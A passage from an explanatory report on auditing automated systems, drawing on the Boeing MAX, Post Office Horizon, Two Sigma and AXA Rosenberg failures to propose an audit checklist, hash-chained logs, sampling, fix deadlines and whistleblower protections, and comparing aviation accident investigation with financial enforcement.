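Later reviews found that the pressure had not gone away. An expert panel that the law created reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit to make retaliation harder, but managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings. The inspector general (2024) called the FAA's processes for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems ineffective. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for alleged violations. It claimed, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the authorised employees to approve a MAX that did not meet standards so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

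The alleged incident is evidence that the new rules did not stop pressure, although the authorised employee had identified the defect and the FAA had found out. That month the FAA also let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some new MAX aircraft, a power it had withdrawn in 2019. The FAA and Boeing now issue the certificates in alternate weeks, so the agency can compare what each finds.

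### An audit checklist

The failures at the Post Office, the two investment firms and Boeing suggest six requirements.

| Requirement | What the auditor checks | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reporting line | Can the managers under audit dismiss the auditor or edit the report? | The Post Office dismissed Second Sight |
| Tamper-resistant logs | Can anyone change a record or a setting without leaving a trace? | Staff could alter Horizon accounts and Two Sigma's models |
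| Tests on actual decisions | Do the results agree with evidence from outside the system? | Branch auditors treated Horizon's figures as correct |
| Deadlines for known errors | How long has each known error been open, and who accepted the delay? | Two Sigma waited 53 months |
| Protection for staff who report | What happened to people who raised problems, and to the problems? | AXA Rosenberg told staff to keep quiet |
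| Route to contest a result | Can affected people see the evidence and reach someone independent? | Subpostmasters could not see the error log |

**Tamper-resistant logs** can use the same kind of fingerprint, or hash, that identifies a version of software. Each new record's hash also covers the previous one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, record n)

In a hash-chained log, changing one record changes its hash and every later one, so an auditor can see that somebody altered the log. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the firm should send the latest one to an outside party every day. These checks can show only that nobody has changed a record since the system made it. A log of the Dalmellington delivery could have preserved all four entries unchanged, and the total would still have been wrong by £24,000.

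An audit sample should include random cases as well as disputed ones. Suppose the company with the supplier-payment agent believes that 0.4% of payments are wrong, and its auditors check 500 random payments against contracts and bank records. They should find about two errors. If they find six, the company's figure is probably too low, because a true rate of 0.4% would produce six or more errors in less than 2% of such samples. Checking only disputed payments could have missed this, since suppliers complain about underpayments much more reliably than overpayments.

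A deadline for fixing a fault needs a consequence for missing it. Suppose the auditors trace some of the errors to a fault that causes 20 wrong payments a month, each losing the average $2,060. The company would lose $206,000 if it took five months to fix the fault, and about $2.2 million if it took as long as Two Sigma did. It could give the agent's owner 30 days to fix the fault, after which the agent would lose permission to make that type of payment unless the board's audit committee extended the deadline in writing. If a fault could drain the account, payments should stop at once.

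Governments can apply the same discipline to inquiries. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) gave the government and, where appropriate, the Post Office and Fujitsu until 10 October 2025 to respond to its recommendations. The Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) followed that month. The government now tracks the recommendations on a public dashboard, according to the Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026). Tracking makes missed commitments easier to see, but it can't guarantee that anyone carries out the recommendations.

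Staff need a way to report errors that bypasses their manager, because at AXA Rosenberg the person who suppressed the report was at the top of the firm. Auditors should also check employment contracts for terms that discourage reporting. The SEC found that Two Sigma had violated SEC whistleblower protection rules by requiring departing employees to state that they had not complained to a government agency.

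EU data protection law gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. People who contest a result should receive the records of their own case and any known errors that could have affected it. Someone outside the team that made the decision should hear the complaint, and the organisation should stop collecting the disputed money in the meantime. Complaints should also go to the auditors, who can look for patterns across them. Many subpostmasters recalled the Post Office's helpline staff telling them that nobody else had their problem.

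### Accident reports and enforcement orders

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, the country where an accident happens must investigate it, whether or not anybody has broken a rule. The sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, and the investigation may not assign blame. Investigators should send out a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within a year if they can. US law also bars the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions on probable cause from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

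US pilots, air traffic controllers and aircraft mechanics can also report errors that did no harm, through a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes their names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The reports can't show how common an error is, because people choose what to report, but they can reveal a hazard before it kills anyone.

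Financial firms mostly learn from enforcement orders. A regulator starts from a suspected violation, and the order sets out the facts that support it. The firm usually settles, so no court tests the account. The SEC's order on Knight Capital came 14 months after the firm's losses, and the British notices on Citigroup came two years after the mistaken basket of trades. An error that breaks no rule, or that happens to make money, may never become public.

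Aviation investigations are not always faster than financial enforcement. Ethiopia took almost four years to publish its final report on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, though its preliminary report came out within a month, as did Indonesia's on the Lion Air crash. The SEC can also fine firms and ban people from the industry, whereas the NTSB can't make anyone adopt its recommendations. The threat of punishment may lead some firms to correct errors and others to hide them.

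Some financial rules are closer to aviation's. US exchanges and clearing houses must promptly report serious system failures to the SEC, but most trading firms don't have to. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the rule to large brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Since January 2025, EU financial firms have had to report major technology incidents to their supervisors within 24 hours of learning of them, and submit a final report about a month after their interim one. Other firms can't learn much from these reports because supervisors don't normally publish them.

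In *The National Transportation Safety Board* (2011), Fielding, Lo and Yang suggest the NTSB as a model for investigating financial crises. Trading firms would resist publishing details of their code and positions, and a public report on a weakness could help someone exploit it. An investigator could publish the report after the firm had fixed the fault and leave out its trading strategy. Other firms could have learned from Knight's reused flag or AXA Rosenberg's mixed units without knowing which shares either firm wanted to buy.
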